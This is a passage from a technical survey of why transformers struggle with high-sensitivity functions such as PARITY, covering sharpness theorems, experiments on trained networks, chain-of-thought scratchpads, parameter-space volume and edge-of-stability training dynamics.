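The theorem fixes the size of the perturbation and then lets the length grow. Any fixed bias erases the difference beyond some length, although at any fixed length a small enough bias does no harm. If the perturbation shrank first, the sharpness would be zero for any function, because there are only finitely many strings at a fixed length and the output on each one varies continuously with the weights. The theorem therefore rules out a single set of weights that tolerates a fixed amount of noise at all lengths, but it does not imply that a PARITY solution at 30 bits is sharp.

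The theorem also allows the weights to vary with $n$, as long as the constant $C$ from the previous section stays bounded. Since $C$ leaves out the first layer's keys and queries, the theorem still applies to a transformer that multiplies its first-layer attention scores by $\log n$. This scaling lets transformers handle FIRST on long strings, but their solutions to PARITY remain sharp.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) takes the theorem to predict that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$. The paper calls other tasks "easy" only as shorthand for "not hard". This caution is justified, because the lack of a lower bound does not show that a flat solution exists.

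MAJORITY illustrates the gap. The simplest solution averages the bits, coded as −1 and +1, and checks the sign. Suppose a weight change shifts the average by 0.02. At odd lengths below 50, the average is always more than 0.02 from zero, so no answer changes. At 101 bits, the shift changes about 8% of the answers. At 10,001 bits, it changes about 48%, because typical averages are about 0.01 from zero. This solution also becomes brittle, but at greater lengths than a solution that depends on detecting differences of $1/n$.

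Training minimizes the error on a sample, whereas the sharpness in the theorem averages over all $2^n$ strings. Hahn and Rofin note that the bound also holds on average over random training sets, even if a set contains no two strings that differ in a single bit. At long lengths, a flat minimum of the training loss should then correspond to a low-sensitivity function. Strictly, this averaging applies to weights chosen independently of the sample, and trained weights depend on it. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments on 10-bit functions, however, sharpness on the training set was almost the same as on all inputs.

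### How the proof works

The MLP adds a bias just before each layer normalization, so a random change to all the weights also changes this bias randomly. Hahn and Rofin ask how likely a vector is to still have a very small standard deviation (below $n^{-3/d}$) after such a change. This happens only if the change to the bias almost exactly cancels the vector's existing variation. In $d$ dimensions, the probability of landing within a small distance of a given point falls roughly as the $d$-th power of that distance, so this cancellation would be fairly common in two dimensions but is extremely rare in 128.

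With this threshold, the accident has probability of order $n^{-3}$ for any one vector. The sensitivity at a string $x$ depends on the network's runs on $x$ and its $n$ neighbours, and each run has $n$ positions. This gives about $n^2$ vectors per layer, so the chance that the accident happens to any of them is of order $1/n$. The random change also has a small chance of leaving one of the $L$ biases almost unchanged, which adds the term $L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$.

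If there is no accident, each normalization factor is at most $n^{3/d}$, so the squared blowup is at most of order $n^{6L/d}$. The bound on individual strings from the previous section then limits the sensitivity of the perturbed transformer, on almost all strings, to the order of

$$C\,n^{\frac12+\frac{6L}{d}}\sqrt{\log n}.$$

The exponent is below 1 exactly when $d>12L$, which explains the width condition. For two layers and $d=128$, the exponent is about 0.59. The constant $C$ varies smoothly with the weights, so it changes little under a small perturbation. The perturbed transformer therefore does not have an average sensitivity of order $n$, even if the original did.

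The expansion into parities shows that two functions with such different sensitivities also differ in their outputs. Average sensitivity counts each squared weight once for every bit in its parity, so a function with low average sensitivity can put only a little weight on parities of many bits. PARITY puts all of its weight on the parity of all $n$ bits. If the perturbed transformer has an average sensitivity of 100 at $n=10{,}000$, its squared weight on that parity is at most $100/10{,}000=0.01$, and the weight itself is at most 0.1. The mean squared difference from PARITY is then at least $(1-0.1)^2=0.81$.

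Other functions spread their weight over parities of different sizes, so the general lemma needs a cutoff between few bits and many. For a function with outputs ±1, the cutoff is its average sensitivity divided by a number $\alpha>1$ that one can choose freely. Let $\mu$ again be the limit of $as_n/n$. If the perturbed function's sensitivity is negligible compared with $n$, the lemma gives a mean squared difference of at least

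$$\frac{(\alpha-1)\,\mu}{\alpha-\mu}.$$

### The factor of 2 for outputs of ±1

Hahn and Rofin set $\alpha=2$, which gives $\mu/(2-\mu)$. This is always at least $\mu/2$, as the general theorem requires. To drop the factor of 2 for outputs of ±1, their revised proof uses the inequality $\mu/(2-\mu)\ge\mu$, which for positive $\mu$ holds only at $\mu=1$. The inequality is therefore valid for PARITY but not for a function with $\mu=\tfrac12$, where the left side is $\tfrac13$.

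The claim is correct and can be proved with a larger $\alpha$. At $\mu=\tfrac12$, the lemma gives 0.474 for $\alpha=10$ and 0.4975 for $\alpha=100$, and the value approaches ½ as $\alpha$ grows. The error term also grows, roughly like $\sqrt\alpha$. Since the part of the error that remains on long inputs is exponentially small in $d$, $\alpha$ can grow exponentially with $d$, at a slow enough rate, and the bound still holds. The final term of the theorem keeps its form, with a smaller multiple of $d$ in the exponent.

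No bound stronger than the corrected one holds for every function. A function that shows this returns the parity of the remaining bits if the first bit is +1, and +1 otherwise. Its average sensitivity is $n/2$, so $\mu=\tfrac12$. A second function that outputs 0 when the first bit is +1 and 1 when it is −1 has an average sensitivity of only ¼, and its mean squared difference from the first function is ½.

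### How long the inputs must be, and the role of ε

Theorem 6 holds only in the limit of long inputs, but its proof can be used to estimate how long the inputs must be. A random change to the bias can lift a vector's standard deviation above the threshold $n^{-3/d}$ only if the change is larger than the threshold. With the values in Hahn and Rofin's experiments, noise of 0.02 in each weight and $d=128$, the threshold drops below the noise only for inputs longer than $10^{72}$ bits.

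Other thresholds shorten this length. For two layers, the proof works with any threshold that shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/8}$, which reaches 0.02 at about 39 trillion bits. Kövér and colleagues generalize this step and bound the influence of each bit separately. For two layers, their version allows a threshold close to $n^{-1/4}$, which reaches 0.02 at about six million bits, but their constant also depends on the first layer's keys and queries. The proofs therefore don't guarantee sharpness at the lengths used in the experiments, so the evidence there has to come from measurement.

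The constant $\varepsilon$ also limits the theorem. Kövér and colleagues prove that when $\varepsilon$ is positive and the weights are bounded, a weight change of norm $\rho$ moves the output by at most $\rho$ times a constant that does not depend on input length. The sharpness is then at most a constant times $\rho^2$, so it tends to zero as $\rho$ shrinks, whether the limit in $\rho$ or in input length is taken first.

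This doesn't contradict Theorem 6. A positive $\varepsilon$ also caps the blowup, and with a bounded $C$ the average sensitivity can then grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Average sensitivity divided by $n$ therefore tends to zero, and so does the theorem's lower bound. The bound is nontrivial only for $\varepsilon=0$. On short inputs, a transformer with a practical $\varepsilon$ may behave as it would with $\varepsilon=0$, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

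### Sharpness measured in trained transformers

Hahn and Rofin tested the connection by training transformers on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN at lengths from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random initializations for each function and length. They used the same kind of encoder as in their experiment on parameter norm and blowup, with two layers and $d=128$, and trained each network for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024 random strings of a single length, using AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a weight decay of 0.1. To estimate sharpness, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights and measured the mean squared change in output. Straight lines fitted to sharpness against length gave the following results:

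| Function | Increase in sharpness per added bit | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0.050 | 0.88 |
| MAJORITY | 0.0018 | 0.67 |
| FIRST | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| MEAN | −0.00002 | −0.07 |

For PARITY, sharpness rose about 28 times as fast as for MAJORITY and approached 1, the theorem's limiting value, at around 30 bits. The line for MAJORITY rose by less than 0.05 over the whole range. The correlation for FIRST was weak but statistically significant, and the correlation for MEAN was not significant. These results agree with the predicted division between PARITY and the other three functions, and show that PARITY solutions become sharp at lengths far below those the proof covers.

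The average squared change is 1 if all outputs move to 0, but also if a quarter of the answers flip between +1 and −1 and the rest stay the same. A value of 1 therefore does not by itself show that the perturbed networks had completely lost the ability to compute PARITY. The theorem sets a lower bound for long inputs, so sharpness could keep rising above 1.

The experiment used only one noise level, so it tests what happens at that level as inputs get longer, but not whether much smaller perturbations would also break the network on somewhat longer strings. The same noise is also a larger relative change for networks with small weights and a large blowup than for networks that compute the same function with larger weights.

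Hahn and Rofin again discarded runs that did not converge. This makes sense for measuring the sharpness of solutions, but it means the PARITY results describe only the solutions that training found. If flatter solutions are easier to find, the measurements understate how sharp PARITY solutions typically are. They also do not show how often training failed.

Lintilhac and Shaikh point to the MLP as another possible source of sharpness besides layer normalization. An MLP can compute PARITY from the number of ones by approximating a function that alternates between two values as the count rises. This function curves strongly, so small errors in the weights can change the answer. For example, if an error inflates every count by 4%, the MLP treats 25 ones as 26 and gives the wrong answer. An MLP with fixed weights can switch only a limited number of times, so this method fails on long enough inputs,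 but at 30 bits it could account for some or all of the measured sharpness.

For longer inputs, Hahn and Rofin reduced the vectors to four coordinates to save computation. Training on PARITY was not feasible in this setting. Sharpness rose with length for MAJORITY but depended little on length for FIRST and MEAN. This fits the calculation above, in which a fixed shift of the average changes more and more of MAJORITY's answers as inputs get longer. These networks don't test Theorem 6 itself, because the theorem requires $d>24$ for two layers.

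### Architectures outside the theorem

The width condition excludes few large models. LLaMA 7B, for instance, has 32 layers and $d=4{,}096$, well above the required 384. But the proof does not apply to LLaMA, because it is a causal decoder, normalizes with RMSNorm, and has no MLP biases. Hahn and Rofin sketch how random changes to other weights could replace the change to the bias when a normalization directly follows attention. A similar argument might work for models without biases.

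The part of the proof about biases does not depend on causal masking, because a random bias disturbs small vectors in the same way whichever positions they attend to. However, the bound on the influence of a single bit fails at the early positions of a decoder, which is the obstacle to extending the proof to decoders. The theorem also covers only networks with a single output. Hahn and Rofin leave open how to define sensitivity for tasks whose output is a sequence, such as translation.

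The PARITY construction in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* falls outside the theorem because its positional vectors grow with the input, which makes $C$ unbounded. It still seems to be brittle. It selects the position $i$ that equals the number of ones by finding the peak of a quadratic function of $1/i$. Neighbouring values of $1/i$ differ by about 0.0001 near position 100 and by about 0.000001 near position 1,000. An error in one of the weights shifts the peak by a similar amount at every length, so the tolerance for errors shrinks with the square of the position. This suggests that the link between sensitivity and sharpness may extend beyond the networks the theorem covers.

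Finally, Theorem 6 concerns the loss landscape and not training, which did reach sharp PARITY solutions at up to 30 bits.

### Why intermediate steps remove the problem

Transformers learn PARITY well when they can write intermediate results in a scratchpad, also called a chain of thought. For the string 1011, the model writes the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the answer. Each step depends only on the previous parity and the next input bit, so flipping any other input bit doesn't change that step as long as the written parities stay the same.

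Theorem 7 of Hahn and Rofin generalizes this to any finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. With 8 states and 4 symbols, these take $3+2=5$ bits, so each step has sensitivity at most 5, however long the string is. Theorem 6 therefore gives no lower bound on sharpness.

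The final answer still depends on every input bit, but no single pass through the network has to produce that dependence. A change to the first bit reaches the answer through $n$ successive passes, each writing a token that the next one reads. Layer normalization never has to recover a signal from an average over the whole string.

Most theoretical accounts of intermediate steps explain how they help with problems that a single pass cannot express. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that these accounts don't explain why the steps help with PARITY, which a single pass can express. Sensitivity explains why they help in this case.

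Hahn and Rofin measured the sharpness of small encoder-decoder transformers, with two layers and $d=32$, that wrote out the running parities. Sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits and showed no clear increase with length. Theorem 6 allows this result but does not predict it, because without a lower bound, sharpness could be low or high. The comparison with single-pass networks is imperfect because the architecture and width differ. But the range of lengths is about ten times as large as in the single-pass experiments, and a rise like the one for PARITY in a single pass would have been easy to see.

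Later experiments support the view that the content of the intermediate steps matters. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers trained with a chain of thought computed PARITY perfectly at every length from 8 to 256. When the chain was erased, their accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. Models trained only on the final answer reached 66% at 8 bits and 50% on longer strings. Replacing the chain with a fixed filler token didn't help. Filler gives the network more positions to compute with, but it doesn't break the function into less sensitive steps.

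In the same paper, transformers without a chain solved PARITY in 15 of 18 runs when they received dense supervision, meaning training targets beyond the final answer. A simple reading of the sharpness theory would not suggest this result. Sharpness may make single-pass solutions hard to find from the final answer alone, but training can find them when the signal is rich enough.

The number of earlier tokens each step depends on also matters in practice. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained transformers to write the running parity only after every $k$-th bit, for $k$ from 1 to 4, so that each written token depends on $k+1$ earlier tokens. This number affected performance on strings longer than those in training more than scratchpad length did. Theorem 7 does not distinguish these cases, because the sensitivity of a step is bounded for any fixed $k$.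 This suggests that even small differences in the sensitivity of individual steps can matter.

### What follows for longer inputs

Theorem 6 has a consequence for length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those seen in training. Even if some set of weights computes PARITY correctly at every length, training will end near those weights but not exactly on them. By the theorem, a small random deviation is enough to cause large errors on sufficiently long inputs.

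Training on short strings can't remove the deviation, because the deviation has no effect on them. In the example of vectors $\pm(1/n,-1/n)$, an unwanted bias of 0.02 does no harm at 30 bits, where the signal is about 0.033. The training loss is already as low as it can be, so training doesn't push the bias closer to zero. At 100 bits the signal is 0.01, which is smaller than the bias, so the network fails. Training at 100 bits would reduce the bias below 0.01, but the network would still fail on long enough strings.

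Scaling the first layer's attention scores by $\log n$ does not remove this obstacle, because the sharpness remains. Scaling them in higher layers makes $C$ grow with $n$, so the theorem no longer applies and it is an open question whether the obstacle remains.

The argument concerns random deviations, but training errors are not random. An optimizer could in principle leave errors only in harmless directions. Hahn and Rofin did not test this, since they trained and evaluated each network at a single length. Earlier experiments support their explanation, having repeatedly found that transformers fail to generalize on PARITY.

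Other theories predict the same failure without using sharpness. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves, for an idealized model of training, that transformers generalize to longer inputs on any task that can be solved in C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting. In the paper's experiments on tasks that finite automata can solve, transformers generalized well on the tasks that C-RASP can express and poorly on the others.

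*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) refines this by considering the required program length. For the parity of $k$ bits, the program's length grows polynomially with $k$, and the number of training examples needed may grow exponentially. For a related counting task, the program's length grows only polynomially with $\log k$, and the paper finds that a polynomial number of examples is enough. Both kinds of theory therefore predict failure on PARITY, so observing it can't distinguish between them. A better test would be to perturb trained networks slightly and check whether the length at which they fail shrinks as the perturbation grows, which only the sharpness account predicts.

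## How much of parameter space computes sensitive functions

Sharpness describes the loss landscape around a single solution. A related argument concerns how much of parameter space computes a given function. If the weights that compute PARITY fill only a tiny region, random initialization will almost certainly fall outside it, and training may be unlikely to reach it.

Before this idea was applied to transformers, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed that simple functions take up far more of parameter space than complex ones, and that training finds functions roughly in proportion to the space they take up. The argument extends to sensitivity only if sensitive functions take up little of parameter space and training tends to find functions that take up more.

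### Transformers with random weights

Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the average sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs with random weights, mostly on 20-bit strings. When the weights were uniform between −10 and 10, or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, transformers were concentrated at very low sensitivity and LSTMs were not. With Xavier initialization, a common scheme that scales the weights according to the network's width, both architectures had low sensitivity, though that of transformers was somewhat lower.

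Kövér and colleagues measured the whole sensitivity profile. They sampled 500 transformers with two to six layers under each of four initialization schemes (uniform, Gaussian and two versions of Xavier) and estimated the profiles from random 100-bit strings. Under all four schemes, the vast majority of strings had zero or near-zero sensitivity.

Most Boolean functions are sensitive, so a shortage of sensitive functions does not explain this. If one picks a function by tossing a coin for every string, a typical string has a sensitivity of about $n/2$. A string has sensitivity zero only if all $n$ of its neighbours get the same value as the string itself, which has probability $2^{-n}$. Since there are $2^n$ strings, a random function has one such string on average, and the probability that it has any is about $1-1/e\approx0.63$. At 100 bits, about one string in $10^{30}$ has sensitivity zero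 for a random function, while most strings do for a random transformer.

However, some of this skew may be trivial. A network that gives every string the same answer has sensitivity zero, and random biases can easily shift the output so far that no input changes the answer. We therefore cannot tell from a large share of sensitivity-zero strings whether a network computes something like MAJORITY or a constant function.

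### How far the initial bias depends on design

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied which components make networks with random weights compute simple functions. They evaluated the networks on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how much the functions rely on high frequencies, the continuous counterpart of parities of many bits.

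MLPs with rectified linear units almost always computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Multiplying activations together, as attention does, also raised complexity. Residual connections and layer normalization lowered it, and width had no effect.

Layer normalization can also raise sensitivity, but only when the entries of its input vector are nearly equal, which rarely happens with random weights. At typical weights, normalization mainly stops larger weights from making the function more complex.

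Teney and colleagues found similar patterns in an untrained GPT-2. They generated 100-token sequences with it and measured how well these compressed. The sequences were fairly simple with the model's default activation function, simpler with rectified linear units, and more complex with tanh or sine. This suggests that the initial bias of transformers is also adjustable, although the compressibility of generated text is a different measure from sensitivity.

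In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later changed the bias on purpose by learning a new activation function for each dataset, choosing its shape to improve performance on held-out data. For image classification this helped little, and the learned functions often resembled ones already in use. In tabular data, small changes in an input often change the answer abruptly. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned functions closed the gap.

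On one of these datasets, they also perturbed the trained weights at random. Perturbing the most accurate network produced functions even more complex than its own, so complex functions had become abundant in that part of parameter space. These experiments show that neural networks do not have to prefer simple functions, but they used mostly MLPs, so they do not show that a different activation function would help a transformer learn PARITY.

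### Long inputs with positive ε

Measurements on random networks provide little information about longer inputs. Kövér and colleagues prove two sets of results for these inputs, one for positive $\varepsilon$ and one for $\varepsilon=0$. Both use margin-based recognition, in which, for some fixed $\xi>0$, the transformer accepts a string if its output is at least $\xi$, rejects it if the output is at most $-\xi$, and otherwise leaves it undecided. This excludes networks that are correct on every string but whose confidence vanishes as strings get longer.

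Suppose $\varepsilon$ is positive and the weights come from a bounded region. One bit can then change the output by at most $C'/n$, where $C'$ is the same for all weights in the region. If the transformer recognizes a function that is not constant, some string and one of its neighbours have opposite answers, so their outputs differ by at least $2\xi$. This is possible only if

$$n\le\frac{C'}{2\xi}.$$

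With $C'=1{,}000$ and $\xi=1$, for example, no weights in the region recognize any non-constant function on more than 500 bits.

At large enough lengths, a transformer either is a constant function or leaves some strings undecided. Kövér and colleagues conclude that it is constant, which omits the second case. For example, suppose a network averages the bits, coded as −1 and +1, and multiplies the result by 100. With a margin of 1, it classifies a string correctly for MAJORITY whenever the average is at least 0.01 from zero. It leaves about 25% of strings undecided at 1,001 bits and about 68% at 10,001 bits. It therefore doesn't strictly recognize MAJORITY at either length, but it is still useful at 1,001 bits.

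They also bound the number of different functions that the region can contain. If two weight settings recognize different functions, their outputs differ by at least $2\xi$ on some string. Since the output changes at a limited rate as the weights change, the two settings must be some minimum distance apart, and a bounded region has room for only so many points at that distance. With $M$ weights, the number of functions is at most

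$$\Big(1+\frac{C_{\mathrm{Lip}}\,\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)}{\xi}\Big)^{M},$$

where $\mathrm{diam}(\Theta)$ is the largest distance between two points in the region and $C_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ is the maximum rate of change. The bound does not depend on $n$, whereas the number of Boolean functions on $n$ bits is $2^{2^n}$.

Any model with finitely many weights of limited precision has a similar limit. A million weights stored in 16 bits each have $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, which is fewer than the number of Boolean functions on 24 bits, so the model cannot compute all of those functions. Counting settings does not show whether the ones it cannot compute are the sensitive ones.

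### Long inputs with ε = 0

Without $\varepsilon$, layer normalization can amplify without limit, and some weights do recognize PARITY at every length. The main theorem of Kövér and colleagues implies that such weights are exceptional. For almost every choice of weights in a bounded region, the transformer has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero at all sufficiently large lengths $n$, where $d$ is again the length of the vectors and $L$ the number of layers. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero: a random draw lands in it with probability zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is never exactly ½. PARITY has no strings of sensitivity zero, so the weights that recognize it at every length form such a set.

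Like Hahn and Rofin's theorem on sharpness, the proof starts from the fact that a random bias rarely leaves a vector nearly constant. Kövér and colleagues add up the small volumes of the biases that do, over every layer and position, for a given string and its $n$ neighbours. For all other biases, the influence of each bit on the output shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so for large enough $n$ no single flip can move the output across the margin.

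This bound applies to random changes around one weight setting. The proof extends it to the whole region by covering the region with small cubes and applying the bound in each. This shows that at any given length, the share of weight settings with too few sensitivity-zero strings is small. The last step combines the results for all lengths using the Borel–Cantelli lemma. By this lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events occur. The shares shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so almost every weight setting has too few sensitivity-zero strings at only finitely many lengths, though the last such length can differ between settings.

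For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, with $d=4{,}096$ and $L=32$, the exponent is about 59. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, and $n^{59}$ exceeds this number until the length reaches about 535 bits, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter strings. For two layers and $d=128$, the exponent is about 27 and the minimum possible length is about 206 bits. The experiments used 100-bit strings and a small positive $\varepsilon$, so they agree with the direction of the theorem but do not test it. The proof needs far longer inputs, because $n$ has to outgrow a constant that is exponential in the weights.

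Kövér and colleagues take the experiments to suggest that the number of sensitivity-zero strings grows exponentially, but they leave the proof open. It seems to follow from their own bound by averaging. For any fixed string, the share of weight settings that give it a non-zero sensitivity shrinks like a power of $n$, at the same rate for every string. The share of strings with non-zero sensitivity, averaged over all weight settings, must then shrink at that rate too. For $d>6L+1$ the rate is fast enough for the Borel–Cantelli lemma to apply, so almost every transformer gives at least half of all strings a sensitivity of zero at all sufficiently large lengths.

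### Why FIRST and sparse parities are excluded too

The theorem also excludes functions that look easy. Every string has sensitivity 1 in FIRST and sensitivity $m$ in a sparse parity (the parity of $m$ fixed positions in a longer string). Since no string has sensitivity zero in either function, almost no weights compute either one at every length. But neither function is hard under the average-sensitivity account. Their average sensitivities stay at 1 and $m$ however long the string is, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem sets no lower bound on the sharpness of their solutions.

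Kövér and colleagues hold one set of weights fixed across all lengths, while Hahn and Rofin let the first layer's attention scores grow with $n$, which is enough to compute FIRST. The exclusion of FIRST therefore concerns length generalization, and it fits Chiang and Cholak's experiments.

The theorem is a poor guide to what transformers learn at a given length. It puts all the functions discussed here in the same class, but transformers learned only some of them in experiments. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 100-bit strings. All those trained on FIRST learned it perfectly, with sensitivities clustered at 1. Those trained on PARITY did not reach its profile, in which every string has sensitivity 100, and the results for parities of 5 to 50 of the bits were similar. But Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learned parities of 4 bits in 40-bit strings and generalized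 nearly perfectly.

### The conjecture about MAJORITY

MAJORITY has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem does not exclude it. The transformers trained on it at 100 bits learned it perfectly. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights recognizing MAJORITY with a fixed margin at every length has positive volume.

A network can compute MAJORITY by averaging the ±1 bits and checking the sign, but this solution tolerates less bias as the input gets longer. At 101 bits, the average is always at least $1/101$ from zero. If a bias $b$ shifts the average, then, ignoring the margin, the network computes MAJORITY exactly when $b$ is smaller than $1/101$ in size. For $b$ uniform between −1 and 1, this happens about 1% of the time at 101 bits and 0.01% of the time at 10,001 bits. The volume of working biases is positive at every length, but only $b=0$ works at all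 lengths, so the set of biases that always work has measure zero.

The conjecture also conflicts with a lemma in the same paper. The lemma bounds the blowup on a given string and any chosen set of its neighbours, so it applies to a string one vote from a tie and a single neighbour with the opposite answer. For all but a vanishing share of weights, the two outputs get closer together as $n$ grows, until they can no longer lie on opposite sides of the margin. If $d>2L+1$, the weights that recognize MAJORITY at every length must therefore have measure zero.

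The same argument works for every function that is not constant at long lengths, since each has some pair of neighbours with opposite answers. Having measure zero in the limit therefore does not distinguish sensitive functions from insensitive ones. If volume explains why transformers learn MAJORITY and struggle with PARITY, the two functions must differ in volume at a given length. The theorem doesn't give these volumes, and the argument above gives the same upper bound for both.

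### From volume to training

Kövér and colleagues connect their result to training through Bayesian inference. They treat random initialization as the prior and condition on the training data to get a posterior. Any set with probability zero under the prior also has probability zero under the posterior. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference.

For sets of measure zero, this assumption may be unnecessary. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves that for almost all step sizes, a step of gradient descent cannot move a set of positive volume into a set of measure zero. A finite number of steps from a random start therefore misses any fixed set of measure zero. Some step sizes are exceptions. On the loss $\theta^2$, a step size of 0.5 takes every starting point to exactly 0 in one step, while a step size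 of 0.25 only halves the distance. The theorem covers attention layers but not yet residual networks, and it applies to plain gradient steps, whereas transformers are usually trained with variants such as AdamW.

Training can get arbitrarily close to a set without reaching it, as $\theta$ does with 0 when the step size is 0.25. At a fixed input length, getting close is enough. If some weights recognize a function with some margin, and no vector is exactly constant before normalization, then all sufficiently similar weights recognize it too. These weights fill a region of positive volume, and the measure-zero argument does not rule out training finding it. Hahn and Rofin's transformers did find solutions for PARITY at up to 30 bits.

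The remaining argument concerns relative volume. Suppose two functions fit the training data, one taking up 1% of parameter space and the other 0.0001%. A search that draws random weights until some fit will return the first function 10,000 times as often as the second. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) found that gradient training can behave much like this. For a fully connected network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, a few tens of the $2^{100}$ possible labellings of 100 test images accounted for 90% of the probability, both under gradient training and under an estimate of random sampling.

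Random search does not always generalize as well as gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network. They proved that random search's generalization falls to chance level as the network gets wider, although gradient descent is known to generalize well in this setting. As the network gets deeper, random search's generalization becomes nearly perfect.

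*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated what random search would find in small image classifiers with 30, 300 and 600 training examples. Gradient training generalized better than random search, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew. None of these studies used transformers or measured sensitivity.

Training can reach a region of parameter space with very small volume, even where, among functions that fit the data, it favours those with more volume. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to zero error on 1,000 randomly labelled strings. Each weight setting agrees with exactly one of the $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so the average labelling occupies $2^{-1000}$ of parameter space. Random search would never find such weights, but gradient descent did, because it follows the slope of the loss.

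Volume is therefore more convincing as an explanation of which function a network learns when several fit the data. A task from *Neural Redshift*, computing sums modulo a small number (a relative of PARITY), looks like such a case. An MLP with rectified linear units fitted the training data but failed to generalize on the harder versions. Some networks with other activation functions did generalize after Teney and colleagues tuned them towards higher complexity.

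Hahn and Rofin, by contrast, trained transformers on PARITY with a fresh batch of random strings at every step, so over a long run no function of low sensitivity fits the data. A transformer that fails in this setting has failed to reach the region of parameter space that computes PARITY, rather than found a simpler function that fits equally well. Whether it reaches that region depends on the optimizer's path as well as the region's size.

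## Whether training itself selects low-sensitivity solutions

Gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope there is $\lambda w$, so a step of size $\eta$ (also called the learning rate) moves the weight from $w$ to

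$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ is below −1 and each step lands further from the minimum, on the opposite side. For a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$, the limit is 200. A curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so the distance halves with each step, while a curvature of 250 gives −1.5 and the distance grows.

Gradient descent could not stay at any solution for a sensitive function if all of them were sharper than this limit. Hahn and Rofin's theorem does not establish that they are, because it concerns an average over random directions, while the limit applies to the steepest direction. At an exact fit, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight raises the squared error by about $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For $\sigma=0.02$, a sharpness of 1, about the value measured for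 PARITY at 30 bits, corresponds to a total curvature of 5,000. Just 25 directions with a curvature of 200, the limit for a step size of 0.01, could produce this total, and a network has as many directions as weights. By this rough estimate, gradient descent with that step size could settle at a PARITY solution.

### The edge of stability

Training often runs at this limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues studied full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. The largest curvature typically rose to about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

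Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained in 2023 why training does not diverge at this point, and called the mechanism self-stabilization. When the curvature exceeds the limit, the weights swing along the direction of highest curvature with growing amplitude. These swings raise the loss more where the curvature is higher, so gradient descent also drifts toward weights with lower curvature. Once the curvature is below the limit, the swings die down.

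The two-weight loss $\tfrac12 s x^2$ illustrates self-stabilization. Every point with $x=0$ and $s>0$ is a minimum with curvature $s$. Suppose the step size is $\eta=0.01$, $s$ starts at 210 and $x$ is tiny but not zero. At first $x$ grows by 10% per step and changes sign each time. The slope in $s$ is $\tfrac12x^2$, so $s$ falls faster as $x$ grows. Once $s$ drops below 200, $x$ begins to shrink, and $s$ settles at about 190. If $s$ instead starts at 150, $x$ shrinks immediately and $s$ hardly moves. Self-stabilization therefore puts a ceiling on curvature but does not favour flatter minima below it. Smaller steps raise the ceiling, which is 2,000 when $\eta=0.001$.

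Noise can add a preference for flatter solutions below the ceiling. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, so it keeps moving after reaching a minimum. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) summarizes earlier theory in which this movement drifts toward flatter regions over on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, or 10,000 for a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$. The drift depends on the slope differing between batches. A network that fits every example exactly has a slope of zero on each of them, so in Boolean tasks without label noise the drift should fade as the fit becomes exact.

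### What changes for Adam

Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for transformers, differ from plain gradient descent in two ways. They average recent gradients, with a parameter $\beta_1$ that sets how slowly old ones fade, and they divide each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. For full-batch Adam, Cohen and colleagues found in 2022 that the limit applies to the curvature after this rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it as

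$$\frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

With the common $\beta_1=0.9$, the second factor is 19. At Hahn and Rofin's learning rate of 0.0003, the limit is about 127,000. For a weight whose gradient typically has size 0.01, this permits an ordinary curvature of up to about 1,270, and larger gradients permit more. The paper notes that the ordinary curvature can therefore keep rising under Adam. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes that yet another quantity, "active curvature", determines stability, so the right measure is still under discussion.

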